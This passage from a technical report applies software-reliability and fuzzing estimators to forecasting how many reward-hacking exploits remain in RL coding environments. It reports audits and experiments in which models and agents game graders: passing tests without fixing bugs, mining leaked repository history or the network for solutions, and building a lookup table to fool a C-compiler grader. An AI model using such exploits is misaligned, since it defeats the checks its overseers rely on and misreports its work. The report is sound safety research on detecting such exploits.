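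The falling-exploration case starts with twice as many exploits. The number undiscovered drops from 96 to 72 and then to 60. If all the exploits share the same rate at any given moment, the rate added up over the first interval is $\ln(96/72)$, or about 0.29. Over the second it is $\ln(72/60)$, or about 0.18, a fall of 37 percent. A similar fall in the third interval would give 6.5 finds, which is indistinguishable in practice from 6. If the rate kept falling this way, the policy would find only about 16 more exploits however long the run lasted, and about 44 would remain in the environment undiscovered. If exploration instead returned to its original level after the second interval, the next 100,000 rollouts would reveal about 15.

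In the last column, 48 exploits behave exactly as in the first. The other 60 come within reach after 200,000 rollouts, and each then has the same discovery rate as the others. In the next interval, the policy finds half of the 72 undiscovered exploits, 6 from the original group and 30 from the new one. Data from the first 200,000 rollouts would have given no sign of those 30.

More data from the same run would not solve the problem. Let $m(t)$ be any smooth, rising curve of expected finds, and choose any pool size $N$ larger than the curve's final value. If every exploit has the rate

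$$\phi(t)=\frac{m'(t)}{N-m(t)},$$

where $m'(t)$ is the slope, then a pool of $N$ exploits produces exactly that curve. If the pool size has a Poisson distribution with mean $N$, as in the Goel–Okumoto model, even the random scatter around the curve is the same for every $N$. A longer record can rule out a pool of 48 with a constant rate, but it cannot rule out a pool of 48 with a changing one, as long as it contains fewer than 48 finds. The discovery curve alone therefore cannot separate an emptying pool from a change in the tester.

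Miller showed that if each exploit has a constant discovery rate, the intensity must keep falling by smaller and smaller amounts, even if the exploits differ in difficulty. Miller and Sofer (1988) used this pattern in *A Nonparametric Software Reliability Growth Model* to derive the highest and lowest curves that could continue a given record. If the expected counts in the running example are exactly 24 and 12, any set of constant rates gives between 6 and 12 expected finds in the next interval. The residual count can be anything from 12 upwards. The Goel–Okumoto fit gives the lowest value for both, because its equal rates make discoveries slow down as fast as constant rates allow.

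Ranges this wide can occur outside the example too. Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, generated failures at a constant rate over 100 units of time and compared them with a straight line and a logarithmic curve. Both fit plausibly, but their forecasts for the next 100 units differed by a factor of about two. The range is even wider if rates can change. With 60 exploits newly within reach, the expected count is 36, three times the maximum possible with constant rates.

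### A worst-case bound for an improving policy

Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound, $N/(et)$, also assumes constant rates. It extends fairly easily to a policy that becomes better at finding every exploit by the same factor. The extension below is a new derivation, not a published result.

Suppose exploit $i$ has a base rate $\phi_i$, and training multiplies every rate by $c(t)$. Let

$$C(t)=\int_0^t c(s)\,ds$$

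be the cumulative value of this multiplier. The chance that the exploit is still undiscovered is $e^{-\phi_i C(t)}$, so its average contribution to the intensity is $\phi_i\,c(t)\,e^{-\phi_i C(t)}$. This is largest when $\phi_i=1/C(t)$. Adding the largest possible contributions of $N$ exploits gives

$$\lambda(t)\le\frac{N\,c(t)}{e\,C(t)}.$$

If $c(t)$ is always 1, then $C(t)=t$ and this is the original bound. If the policy improves exponentially, with $c(t)=e^{gt}$, then $C(t)=(e^{gt}-1)/g$ and the bound becomes

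$$\lambda(t)\le\frac{N}{e}\cdot\frac{g}{1-e^{-gt}}.$$

As testing continues, this falls towards $Ng/e$ instead of zero. The table shows the bound for 48 exploits, in finds per 100,000 rollouts.

| Exposure in rollouts | Constant rates | Rates double every 500,000 | Rates double every 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 16.3 |
| 1 million | 1.8 | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| 5 million | 0.4 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

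The bound has a floor because some exploits could have base rates so low that the policy is only now becoming good enough to find them. No single pool could stay at the bound forever, since its 48 exploits would eventually run out, but a builder who does not know the base rates cannot say in advance when. Enough testing guarantees a low average intensity if rates are constant, but if they keep growing exponentially, this bound cannot guarantee an intensity below $Ng/e$, however much testing is done.

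Bishop derived a related result for a sudden change in how people use a program. In a toy example, a program has two branches of equal length, and 99 percent of test runs go down one of them. If users then divide evenly between the branches, the bound rises about 17-fold, because testers have hardly exercised the second branch. Bishop notes that the bound eventually returns to $N/(et)$ if the new pattern of use stays the same and programmers keep fixing faults. The extended bound behaves the same way when $c(t)$ jumps once and then stays constant, and it has a floor only if the policy keeps improving fast enough.

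If exploration narrows instead, $c(t)$ falls and the bound drops faster than $N/(et)$. Because the bound only limits how often the policy finds new exploits, a small value doesn't mean that few exist. In the falling-exploration example, discoveries would almost stop with 44 exploits still in the environment.

The extension also fails for exploits that were previously out of reach. A single multiplier cannot raise a rate from zero, and earlier testing gives no evidence about an exploit that the policy could not yet use. If such an exploit comes within reach at exposure $T_0$ and then has a constant rate, its contribution is at most $1/(e(t-T_0))$, a bound that grows without limit as $t$ approaches $T_0$ from above. In the example with 60 new exploits, the original bound for all 108 would be about 20 finds per 100,000 rollouts, but the actual intensity just after 200,000 rollouts would be about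 50 finds per 100,000.

### Forecasts over short horizons

A policy often changes slowly enough over the next stretch of training to justify using a forecast for that interval, but this does not justify relying on the residual count, the estimated number of exploits still undiscovered.

The table shows fits to the counts of 24 and 12, each assuming a different change in the shared per-exploit rate between the two intervals. The last column assumes that the rate changes by the same proportion again.

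| Change in rate | Pool | Remaining | Expected in next 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 51 percent | 40 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Rises 10 percent | 45 | 9 | 5.5 |
| None | 48 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Falls 10 percent | 52 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Falls 20 percent | 59 | 23 | 6.6 |
| Falls 37 percent | 96 | 60 | 6.5 |
| Falls 49 percent | 1,000 | 964 | 6.1 |

Even a 20 percent fall in the rate nearly doubles the residual count, but adds only 0.6 to the forecast. Across the table, the residual count ranges from 4 to 964, while the forecast stays between 3.5 and 6.6. These differences in the forecast are small compared with chance variation.

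The forecast is more stable than the estimate of how many exploits remain because it depends on the current discovery intensity, which is the number of remaining exploits multiplied by the rate at which each is found. Recent finds give a direct estimate of that intensity. To estimate the number remaining, a builder has to divide the intensity by the per-exploit rate, and the discovery curve gives that rate only if the builder already knows how it has changed since testing began.

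Gradual change is therefore tolerable in a forecast of the next interval if the trend continues, but sudden change is not, even over a shorter horizon. If 60 new exploits have just come within reach, the constant-rate model predicts 0.8 finds over the next 10,000 rollouts, while the correct expectation is 4.8. The forecast is too low by a factor of six, as it is over 100,000 rollouts. A new detector, a patch to a dominant exploit or a change in the task mix can also make the forecast wrong immediately. A builder knows when most of those changes happen, but a new skill may go unnoticed until the policy uses it.

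Whether a forecast horizon is short also depends on how many times training updates the policy during it. Each step of Xiaomi's run used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, so 100,000 rollouts took about four steps. The runs in *SimHack* averaged about 257 rollouts per step. At that rate, 100,000 rollouts would take about 390 steps, which is longer than the average run in that data. The number of steps is only a rough guide, because one large-batch update may change a policy more than one small-batch update. But a constant discovery rate is much easier to defend over four updates than over several hundred, so a builder should state the length of a forecast in both rollouts and updates.

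## What audits and training runs show about exploit discovery

A change in the tester can produce the same discovery curve as a shrinking pool of exploits, so the size of such changes in practice matters. The most direct evidence comes from an audit in which two models of different ability tried to exploit the same tasks.

### Two attackers on the same tasks

The November 2026 version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* compares two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in public code repositories. For each task, the model received the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with an instruction not to reproduce it. The model then proposed up to three patches intended to pass the tests without solving the problem.

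A patch may pass because the attacker fixed the bug rather than found an exploit, so the audit compares each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both. For the second comparison, another model writes a script that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs twice on the reference fix, to exclude inputs whose results vary between runs, and once on each patch. A task counts as hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the reference fix.

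Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three it did so only by reproducing the reference fix. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4 percent. Sonnet 5.5 attacked the full set three times and found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, an average of 57.8 percent, with 35 different tasks across the three runs. Neither the tasks nor the tests had changed, so at least 24 of those 35 tasks had an exploit that Sonnet 4 missed.

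Some patches that differ from the reference fix may still be valid solutions. A stricter count includes only tasks where the difference shows up on an input that the bug report describes. That count is 4 for Sonnet 4 and averages about 11 for Sonnet 5.5. Under either definition, Sonnet 5.5's count is a little over two and a half times Sonnet 4's.

Both attackers had an advantage over a policy in training, which would not normally see the reference fix. With the excerpt removed from the prompt, Sonnet 5.5 found only 14, 18 and 15 hackable tasks, an average of 32.0 percent. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see the excerpt. When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one, and the model may also have memorised some of the fixes. An auditor who did not compare patches with the reference would have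 recorded those 28 as exploits.

Removing 30 lines from the prompt lowered the measured rate by 26 percentage points, while the gap between the two models was 35 points. Changing an auditor's instructions partway through a discovery curve could therefore distort the curve nearly as much as switching to a much better model.

The experiment does not show how discovery changes as one policy learns. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 are separate models, not checkpoints of a single training run, and neither received a reward for its attacks. The audit also counts hackable tasks, not distinct exploits, and all 49 tasks come from just two repositories.

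### A short discovery curve from a fixed attacker

The three Sonnet 5.5 runs come closer to meeting the assumptions of growth models because the model, prompt and tasks stayed the same. The totals in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* imply that 21 tasks were hackable in all three runs, 8 in only two and 6 in only one. On average across the possible run orders, the first run yields 28.3 hackable tasks, the second adds 4.7 and the third adds 2.0.

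The audit does not include a test of the Goel–Okumoto model, but these numbers are enough for a very small one. Fitted to the first two runs, the model estimates a total of 33.9 hackable tasks and predicts 0.8 new ones in the third run. The third run added 2.0 on average, bringing the total to 35, already above the model's estimated total.

Unequal difficulty would produce an error in this direction, but three runs are too few to show that it did here. The fit also treats hackable tasks as if they were exploits.

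More runs of Sonnet 5.5 would help estimate how many tasks it can hack, but not how many a stronger model could. If the audit had run Sonnet 4 repeatedly, its results would presumably have levelled off too. A builder could not have seen from that flat curve that Sonnet 5.5 would hack additional tasks.

### Different searches find different flaws

Testers differ in their aims as well as their ability, and ordinary attempts at a task can expose weak tests that a deliberate attack misses. The same audit used Sonnet 5.5 to attack DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, and confirmed hacks on 9 of 112 tasks. It then examined 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted for the tasks without a confirmed hack, and confirmed that 12 of the patches, on 8 tasks, were wrong.

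The results differ even more by method for Terminal-Bench-Science, where tasks require scientific results instead of code patches. An agent with up to an hour per task to beat the grader failed on all 61 tasks it finished. The audit also corrupted the correct results for 40 tasks in known ways and submitted them to the graders, five of which accepted results that were clearly wrong. A discovery curve based on the agent's attacks would have stayed at zero, even though the agent had tried four of those five tasks.

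A policy in training mostly attempts the task, as the models on the DeepSWE leaderboard did, but it also receives a reward whenever it happens to find a weakness. A separate auditor's discovery curve may therefore omit exploits that the policy will find, even if the auditor is more capable.

### Screening until a round comes up empty

To screen the training environments for its MiMo-V2.6 models, Xiaomi first removed likely leaks, such as build logs, cached files and any repository history from after the task's starting point. A "hack agent" then searched the environments for exploits, checking routes known from early experiments and looking for new ones. It found many that the developers had not seen during training. They closed these and ran the agent again. Later rounds kept exposing more weaknesses, and the developers stopped when the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments.

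Xiaomi plots the share of hackable environments over these cleanup rounds, which is probably the closest published record to a round-by-round discovery curve. But a growth model needs the number of new exploits found in each round and the number of attempts made to find them. The share can stay high because one old leak is still open in many environments, or fall sharply because a single patch closed that leak everywhere.

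The stopping rule is also unreliable because an attacker can find nothing in a round by chance. Suppose the pool of exploits is so large that the hack agent finds an average of one new exploit per round, however many the developers have already closed. Each round then has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing. Developers who stop at the first empty round would stop after an average of about three rounds, even though the discovery rate had not fallen. It would be safer to decide in advance on several further rounds and count the exploits found in all of them.

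Training also involves far more attempts than screening is likely to. Suppose a screening round makes 3,000 attempts and has a 10 percent chance of finding an exploit. Thirty training steps at Xiaomi's batch size produce about 750,000 rollouts, equivalent to 250 such rounds. If the policy were as good at finding exploits as the hack agent, it would find about 25. Early in training it would probably be much worse, since it isn't asked to look for exploits, but it makes more attempts and the reward reinforces any exploit that works.

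Xiaomi kept auditing rollouts during training after the empty round because an evolving policy might find shortcuts that the screening had missed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent throughout the final runs of both MiMo-V2.6 models. This low rate of use does not show how many different exploits the policies found. If the figure covers every rollout, 2 percent of a training step would be about 500 rollouts, which could all use the same exploit or could use dozens.

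The low rate reflects changes to the policy as well as to the environments. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi trained the models on examples in which MiMo recognises its own reward hacking and corrects it. During the runs, an automated grader set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero on many of the coding tasks. Both measures should make the policy less likely to use an exploit, but neither removes the underlying flaw.

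### Leaks in the released MiMo tasks

Other groups have since found leaks in MiMo tasks. Zarov and colleagues found the finished implementation on a repository branch in 519 of 2,698 coding tasks, and those 519 were MiMo tasks. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports leaks in the Git logs of two-thirds of Xiaomi's released environments, and links to a post on MiMo reward hacking by Vals AI, a company that tests models. The two figures need not conflict, because repository history can give away an answer in ways other than a solution left on the main branch.

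Xiaomi does not say whether the tasks it released were the ones it had screened, so these findings may not show that the hack agent overlooked hundreds of exploits. The 2,698 could be most of the roughly 3,000 coding tasks in the release, but they still may not have been screened. Xiaomi also says it removed later commits, and references to them, from every task it prepared. If the released tasks had gone through that step, a finished solution on the main branch would be surprising.

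The screening may have missed the leaks, in which case they show how much can survive a round that finds nothing. But Xiaomi may instead have released versions from before the cleanup, or restored the history by accident when it packaged the tasks. In either of those cases, the released environments would differ from the ones that passed the screening, so the leaks would not show what the screening missed.

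SWE-bench Pro V2 is a clearer case, because the later attack certainly used the repaired version. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, the maintainers of this bug-fixing benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version, with one attempt in each of two settings, and found confirmed hacks on 23. The repair may have removed many exploits, but a good number remained.

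### Totals without rounds

The most natural source of data for a growth model would be a "hacker-fixer loop", in which one agent repeatedly attacks an environment and another fixes the exploits it finds. Each cycle could provide a count of new exploits and a measure of the effort spent finding them.

The published results of such loops are mostly totals. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites a project that used hacker and fixer agents to audit 1,968 terminal tasks and found 323 hackable. It also cites a loop that reduced Claude Opus 5's attack success on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 69.9 to 12.1 percent. This drop is good evidence that the repairs worked against that attacker, but it does not show how many new exploits each round found, so there is no discovery curve to extrapolate.

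No published source appears to give both the number of new exploits in each round of a loop and the amount of testing. The agents' logs would normally contain both, so researchers who run these loops could probably produce these data without new experiments.

### What happens after a patch

The Avalon-M1 audits show that real repairs can depart far from the assumption that each patch removes exactly one exploit. After the builders removed later repository history, 24 of 66 sessions turned to the network. Zarov and colleagues found that network access also accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores in another set of bug-fixing tasks, SWE-rebench V2.

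Xiaomi's examples suggest why exploits in these tasks shift so easily from one source to another. A project's published fix may be available in a newer release, in the project's current source code and in discussions of the bug, so blocking one source leaves the others open. Cutting off network access blocks most of them at once, but some environments need it to install software. Zarov and colleagues therefore wrote rules for each environment that allow the necessary downloads and block sources of the solution.

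The network route was presumably available before the builders removed the history, so the patch made an existing flaw more attractive rather than creating a new one. After the patch, 24 of 66 sessions used the route, so someone reading sessions at random would find it after about three. While the easier route was open, agents had little reason to use the network, and the same reader might have read thousands of sessions without seeing it.

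Another Avalon-M1 case looks more like an incomplete repair. Agents asked to write a C compiler could score well by storing the correct outputs for the public test programs. To prevent this, the environment graded submissions on altered copies of those programs, but the alterations changed only names and spacing. One agent built a table that ignored such differences, matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best legitimate compiler. More substantial alterations made the table fail 98.6 percent of the time, and Zarov and colleagues regard newly generated test programs as the only complete fix.

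Builders can also wrongly believe they have closed an exploit. In one experiment in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a language model wrote extra tests to block known exploits on eight hackable tasks, and another model rated seven of the tasks as repaired. Running the tests on the exploits and the reference fixes showed that only one of those seven repairs worked. Many of the new tests would have rejected the correct solution.

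A constraint that forbids an exploit can encourage it. In one version of the experiment with a hidden reward for "silver", Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v". Using "silver" broke this rule, but the model used the word more. The rule also made the stated task harder, so the hidden reward became the easiest way to increase the total reward.

### When exploits emerge in controlled training

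In a real training run, nobody knows how many exploits are available or how likely the policy was to use each one at the start. In controlled studies, researchers plant a known exploit and record when the policy starts using it. Prime Intellect ran its ancient-forest story experiment on a one-billion-parameter model, rewarding six different words, one per 100-step run. The table adds a rough calculation of how many stories the untrained model would have to write before first using each word.

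| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Expected stories until first use | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 1 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 13 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 64 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 210 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 320 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 640 | More than 100 |

Rarer words generally took longer to spread, but all of them should have appeared early. If the batch size of 128 means 128 stories per step, the model probably used even "Tuesday" within the first five or ten steps, although the word had not reached half of the stories by step 100. The delay between first use and widespread use also varied a great deal, so subtracting a fixed number of steps from the point of widespread use would not give the point of discovery.

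The starting frequencies are uncertain. All six percentages are consistent with a sample of 640 stories. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared once and "copper" twice. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the true frequency of "Tuesday" could be several times higher or lower than the percentage in the table. Builders would have the same problem with real exploits, because the exploits that matter most for a residual count are those they have seen once or not at all.

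The difficulty of the intended task also changed the timing. In a second set of experiments, the model wrote short texts that had to satisfy a list of formatting rules, again with a hidden reward for "silver". When the model earned credit only for satisfying every rule, which it almost never did, the word spread to half the texts by step 38. When only one easy rule counted, which the model satisfied from the start, this took 47 steps. With seven rules and partial credit, the model could keep improving at the intended task, and the word took 77 steps to reach half the texts. The exploit and its reward were the same each time, so the twofold difference came entirely from the task.

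Some exploits did not take hold during the observed training steps. When Prime Intellect told a three-billion-parameter model that it could optimise for any scoring pattern, the model had not begun to use "silver" persistently by step 100. Without the instruction, it began at step 66. The same instruction made the smaller model begin earlier, at step 51 instead of step 64. A run that ends without an exploit is therefore weak evidence that the exploit would not have appeared later, or in a slightly different model.

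Prime Intellect reports one time for each condition and no spread across repeated runs, so differences of ten or fifteen steps may be partly chance. *SimHack* found variation between repeats of the same training recipe, but a single run gives only one discovery time for each exploit. A growth model fitted to one run therefore cannot show whether a late discovery means that the exploit was hard to find or that the run was slow to find it.

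Most of these experiments plant only one exploit at a time, so they cannot test whether finding one makes others easier to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* provides related evidence from programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. Researchers fine-tuned models on some of the exploits and tested them on the rest. Models in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family became more likely to use exploits they had not trained on, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when the prompt asked them to.

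The GPT-OSS result gives reason to doubt the assumption that exploits are discovered independently, although it came from fine-tuning on examples rather than discovering exploits through reinforcement learning. If a policy learns from its first few exploits that graders can be exploited, the discovery rate may rise for each of the others, and a growth model fitted to the early discoveries would forecast too few. EleutherAI's problems would be a good place to check this because the number of exploit types is known in advance, so researchers could compare a growth model's estimated total with the real one.

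## How accurate such forecasts have been in software, security and fuzzing

No one has tested forecasts of reward exploits, but researchers have checked similar forecasts of software failures, operating system vulnerabilities and the code that automated testing tools reach. Their results are the best available guide to how much a builder could trust an exploit forecast.

### Scoring a forecast

To be scored fairly, a forecast must use only data available when it was made. A builder could fit a model to the first ten finds and record its forecast for the eleventh. When the eleventh arrives, the builder refits the model to include it and forecasts the twelfth. Repeating this to the end of the log gives a series of forecasts, each with an outcome that was not used in the fit. If auditors look only every few days, the builder can instead forecast the number of new exploits in the next round.

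A good fit to past data is a much weaker test of a model than accurate prediction. The Goel–Okumoto and logarithmic curves both pass exactly through the counts of 24 and 12, yet their estimates of how much more auditing the environment needs differ sevenfold. Ozment treats goodness of fit as a prerequisite and predictive accuracy as the most important criterion. Rescorla fitted two models to vulnerabilities in a version of Red Hat Linux but did not test the predictions of either, so Ozment considers neither proven.

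Even a sound model can produce bad forecasts. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, points out that a forecast also depends on how the model's parameters are estimated and how those estimates are turned into a prediction. These parts can rarely be checked separately. For example, the standard theory of estimation assumes that data can accumulate without limit, but a program with a finite number of faults can produce only a finite number of failures. Abdel-Ghaly therefore scores the forecasts themselves.

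One way to do this is the *u-plot*. Each forecast gives a probability distribution for the wait until the next find. After the find, the analyst calculates

$$u_i=\hat F_i(t_i),$$

the probability that the forecast had given to a wait no longer than the actual one, $t_i$. Suppose a builder uses the Goel–Okumoto fit to the running example, and the next exploit appears 5,000 rollouts after the first 200,000. The fit gave a 34 percent chance of a find that soon, so $u$ is 0.34.

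If the forecasts are right, the $u$ values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth below 0.1 and half below 0.5. The u-plot compares their cumulative share with a diagonal line, and the largest vertical gap measures the bias. Too many values near zero mean that exploits keep arriving sooner than the model predicted, so the model is too optimistic. *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a note forwarded to a system-safety mailing list, describes the u-plot as a kind of "absolute" assessment of a single model. The plot can miss errors that cancel out, such as optimism early in the record and pessimism later, so analysts also check whether the $u$ values drift over time.

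*Prequential likelihood* compares one model with another. For each model, the analyst multiplies together the probability densities that its forecasts gave to the waits that then occurred:

$$PL=\prod_i \hat f_i(t_i).$$

The model with the larger product has predicted better so far. In the example, the logarithmic model's density for the wait of 5,000 rollouts is about 9 percent higher than the Goel–Okumoto model's. If the wait had been 30,000 rollouts, the Goel–Okumoto density would have been about 24 percent higher than the logarithmic one. A single find is therefore very weak evidence for either model, and a builder needs to see the ratio of the products grow steadily over many finds.

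Brocklehurst and colleagues use the u-plot both to judge past forecasts and to correct later ones, a technique called *recalibration*. If 40 percent of past exploits arrived within the period to which the model gave a 20 percent chance, the builder can read the model's next 20 percent as 40 percent. In general, if $G$ is the distribution of the past $u$ values, the corrected forecast is $G(\hat F(t))$. This works only if the model keeps making the same kind of error. A policy that gains a new skill halfway through training could change the error, and a log of a dozen exploits provides very few points for estimating $G$.

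### Software failures

The standard comparison of models on software data is by Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*. Different models can produce very different predictions for the same program, so they give users a way to find the most suitable model for a particular set of data instead of looking for the best model overall.

Abdel-Ghaly's thesis from the same year shows why they took this approach. It covers ten models for the times between failures, with 18 data records, and eight for failure counts, with 11. Accuracy varied so much that Abdel-Ghaly concluded no model could be trusted in every case. Maximum likelihood forecasts from the Jelinski–Moranda model were especially poor on real failure data, which fits Littlewood and Sofer's finding that the model is usually too optimistic.

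A builder should therefore choose the model that has forecast best on the same environment, or on very similar ones. This is harder for exploits than for software failures. A model needs some discoveries for its first fit and many more before its forecasts can be usefully scored, and an environment with only 15 exploits may have none left by the time one model scores better than the others.

Scores of this kind are also weak evidence about the residual count, because they test only the forecast of the next find. Abdel-Ghaly argues that reliability is what matters, and that the number of remaining faults has a complicated relationship with it. For a builder, the equivalent of reliability is the chance that the next stretch of training reveals a new exploit. In the earlier calculations, this chance was also the quantity that changed least when the assumptions varied.

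### Vulnerabilities in OpenBSD

Security researchers have applied the same models to vulnerabilities, with less control over the testing. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) studied OpenBSD 2.2. The developers of OpenBSD published every change to its source code, so Ozment could trace when each vulnerability entered the code and when it was repaired. The data covered 30 months from the release in December 1997 and contained 39 vulnerabilities.

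Ozment fitted ten models to the monthly counts, and two had an acceptable fit. A binomial model that allows patches to introduce new faults estimated that 10.6 vulnerabilities remained. Yamada's S-shaped model estimated 4.1, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 18.3. Both results suggested that researchers were depleting the pool of vulnerabilities, although Ozment warned that models without depletion might fit the data too.

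Neither paper reports a check of those estimates, but Ozment's later study allows a rough one because it followed the same version of OpenBSD for 54 months. Ozment counted 13 discoveries in 2001 and 2 more in the first five months of 2002. Even without counting the second half of 2000, at least 15 vulnerabilities were found after the first study ended, more than either model had estimated were left. If at least 4 of the 17 discoveries in 2000 came after May, the total also exceeds the upper limit of 18.3. The later study drew on more vulnerability databases, so a few of these might not have counted in the first one. But the estimates were clearly too low, and the true shortfall was probably larger than these counts show, since more vulnerabilities may have remained in 2002.

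Three of the seven models in the 54-month study passed Ozment's tests when related vulnerabilities were grouped. The table shows their scores. Lower is better in the first two numeric columns.

| Model | Largest u-plot gap | Prequential score | Expected days to the next find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musa's logarithmic | 0.12 | 148.35 | 42.5 |
| Geometric | 0.13 | 150.23 | 33.1 |
| Littlewood–Verrall | 0.18 | 150.50 | 33.8 |

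The prequential scores appear to be negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. If they use natural logarithms, the logarithmic model gave the observed discoveries a joint density about 6.6 times higher than the geometric model did. That is a modest advantage across 68 discoveries, and the two models' predictions of when the next discovery would occur differed by more than nine days.

Ozment also reports an estimate from the logarithmic model that 58.4 percent of vulnerabilities had already been found. The model has no finite total number of vulnerabilities, so this figure is better read as a rough index of improvement than as a share. In the same fit, the discovery rate fell by about half over the period, from 0.059 to 0.031 per day.

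Even that fall is uncertain, because a Laplace test for trend could not rule out a constant discovery rate for the grouped data. The models had therefore passed tests of predictive accuracy on data that might contain no trend. A model with a slowly falling rate will predict the next gap quite well even if the true rate is constant, but its long-range forecasts could still be badly wrong.

### Changing effort and related finds

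Ozment's main explanation for the weak trend is that interest in computer security grew enormously between 1997 and 2002, so researchers probably put much more effort into finding vulnerabilities by the end of the period. The rate of discovery could therefore have stayed steady even if the pool of vulnerabilities was shrinking. Ozment could not correct for this, and concluded that the results probably made OpenBSD look less secure than it was.

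In 2006, Ozment and Stuart Schechter analysed a larger set of OpenBSD data. In a correction added to the first study, Ozment says that depletion began later and was slower than that study had predicted. The rate of reports in the old code did decline, as the study had broadly concluded, but a user who had relied on the original fit would have expected the improvement too soon.

Growth models also require discoveries to be independent, and vulnerability discoveries often are not. Ozment describes a study by Gopalakrishna and Spafford that tested five server programs and found that, in each one, discoveries of some types of vulnerability were related and others were not. Ozment later found related discoveries of some types in the OpenBSD data as well, and recommends testing for independence before fitting a model. A builder could do the same with a discovery curve, for example by checking whether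 exploits of one mechanism arrive in clusters.

People also find the same vulnerabilities independently. At least two people independently reported 14 (7.7 percent) of the 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited a discoverer between 2002 and 2004. Most of these repeat reports had to arrive within a few months, because the record closed when Microsoft released a patch. Ozment suggests several causes, including similar search tools and sudden interest in a new type of flaw, and accepts that growth models are less useful when such causes lead different people to the same vulnerabilities.

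Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya proposed an S-shaped logistic model specifically for vulnerabilities. According to Ozment, it had the best overall fit of the models they tried on Windows 95, Windows XP and Red Hat Linux 6.2. They also tested its predictions on three operating systems and were satisfied with the results, particularly when they used the vulnerability density of earlier versions to limit the estimated total. A builder could similarly use the number of exploits per task in finished environments to limit the estimated pool of exploits.

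Ozment's objections about related discoveries and changing code apply to this work too. Alhazmi and Malaiya also proposed a version that used the number of users, rather than calendar time, to measure effort. Ozment saw no evidence that the number of people using a program tracks the number searching it for flaws.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Vulnerability databases usually record only the first discovery of each flaw, but repeat discoveries help estimate how many flaws remain. If testers have seen most flaws many times, they have probably found nearly everything this kind of testing can easily reach, but if they have seen many flaws only once, they have probably missed others.

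Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into an estimator while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Böhme applied it to software in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as a search for new species. He was mainly concerned with fuzzing, where a researcher who had run a fuzzer for a week without finding a vulnerability had no way to estimate the chance that one remained.

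The estimate is the number of items seen exactly once, $f_1$, divided by the number of samples, $n$. To see why this works for exploits, suppose that exploit $i$ has a constant chance $p_i$ of appearing in each rollout, and that nobody patches anything. The chance that it appears exactly once in $n$ rollouts is $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. The chance that it appears for the first time on rollout $n$ is $p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which is smaller by a factor of exactly $n$. Adding up over all exploits gives

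$$\text{expected new exploits on rollout } n=\frac{E[f_1]}{n}.$$

The derivation makes no assumption about how rates differ between exploits, which is a large advantage over the growth models. In the running example, if there were 48 equally likely exploits, an average of 16.6 would have been seen exactly once after 200,000 rollouts. The Good–Turing estimate would then be 8.3 new finds per 100,000 rollouts, the same as the Goel–Okumoto intensity. If the exploits had unequal rates, the Goel–Okumoto figure could be wrong, but the Good–Turing estimate would still be right on average.

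However, the estimate needs repeat sightings of the same exploit. If the builder patches each exploit immediately, every exploit appears exactly once, and the estimate becomes the average discovery rate so far. For 36 finds in 200,000 rollouts, this is 18 per 100,000, more than twice the correct rate.

Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error. Suppose nobody patches the exploits, and 17 of them have appeared once. Training then makes 12 of those 17 more common, so they soon appear again. That leaves 5 exploits that have appeared only once, and the estimate falls from 8.5 to 2.5 per 100,000 rollouts, although the undiscovered exploits are as likely to appear as before.

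The three runs of Sonnet 5.5 on 49 bug-fixing tasks avoid both problems, because neither the model nor the tasks changed between runs. Six tasks were hackable in only one run and eight in exactly two. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give a refined estimate of the number of new items in the next sample, $\hat U$, and an estimate of the number not yet seen, $\hat f_0$. With $t$ samples and $f_2$ items seen twice, these are

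$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{t}\cdot\frac{(t-1)f_1}{(t-1)f_1+2f_2},\qquad \hat f_0=\frac{t-1}{t}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

The formulas, applied to the three runs, predict about 0.9 newly hackable tasks in a fourth run and about 1.5 in unlimited further runs, for a total of 36.5. The earlier Goel–Okumoto fit gave a total of 33.9. Three runs are far too few for much confidence in the new figure, but a fourth would be an easy way to test it.

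### Why feedback biases the estimate

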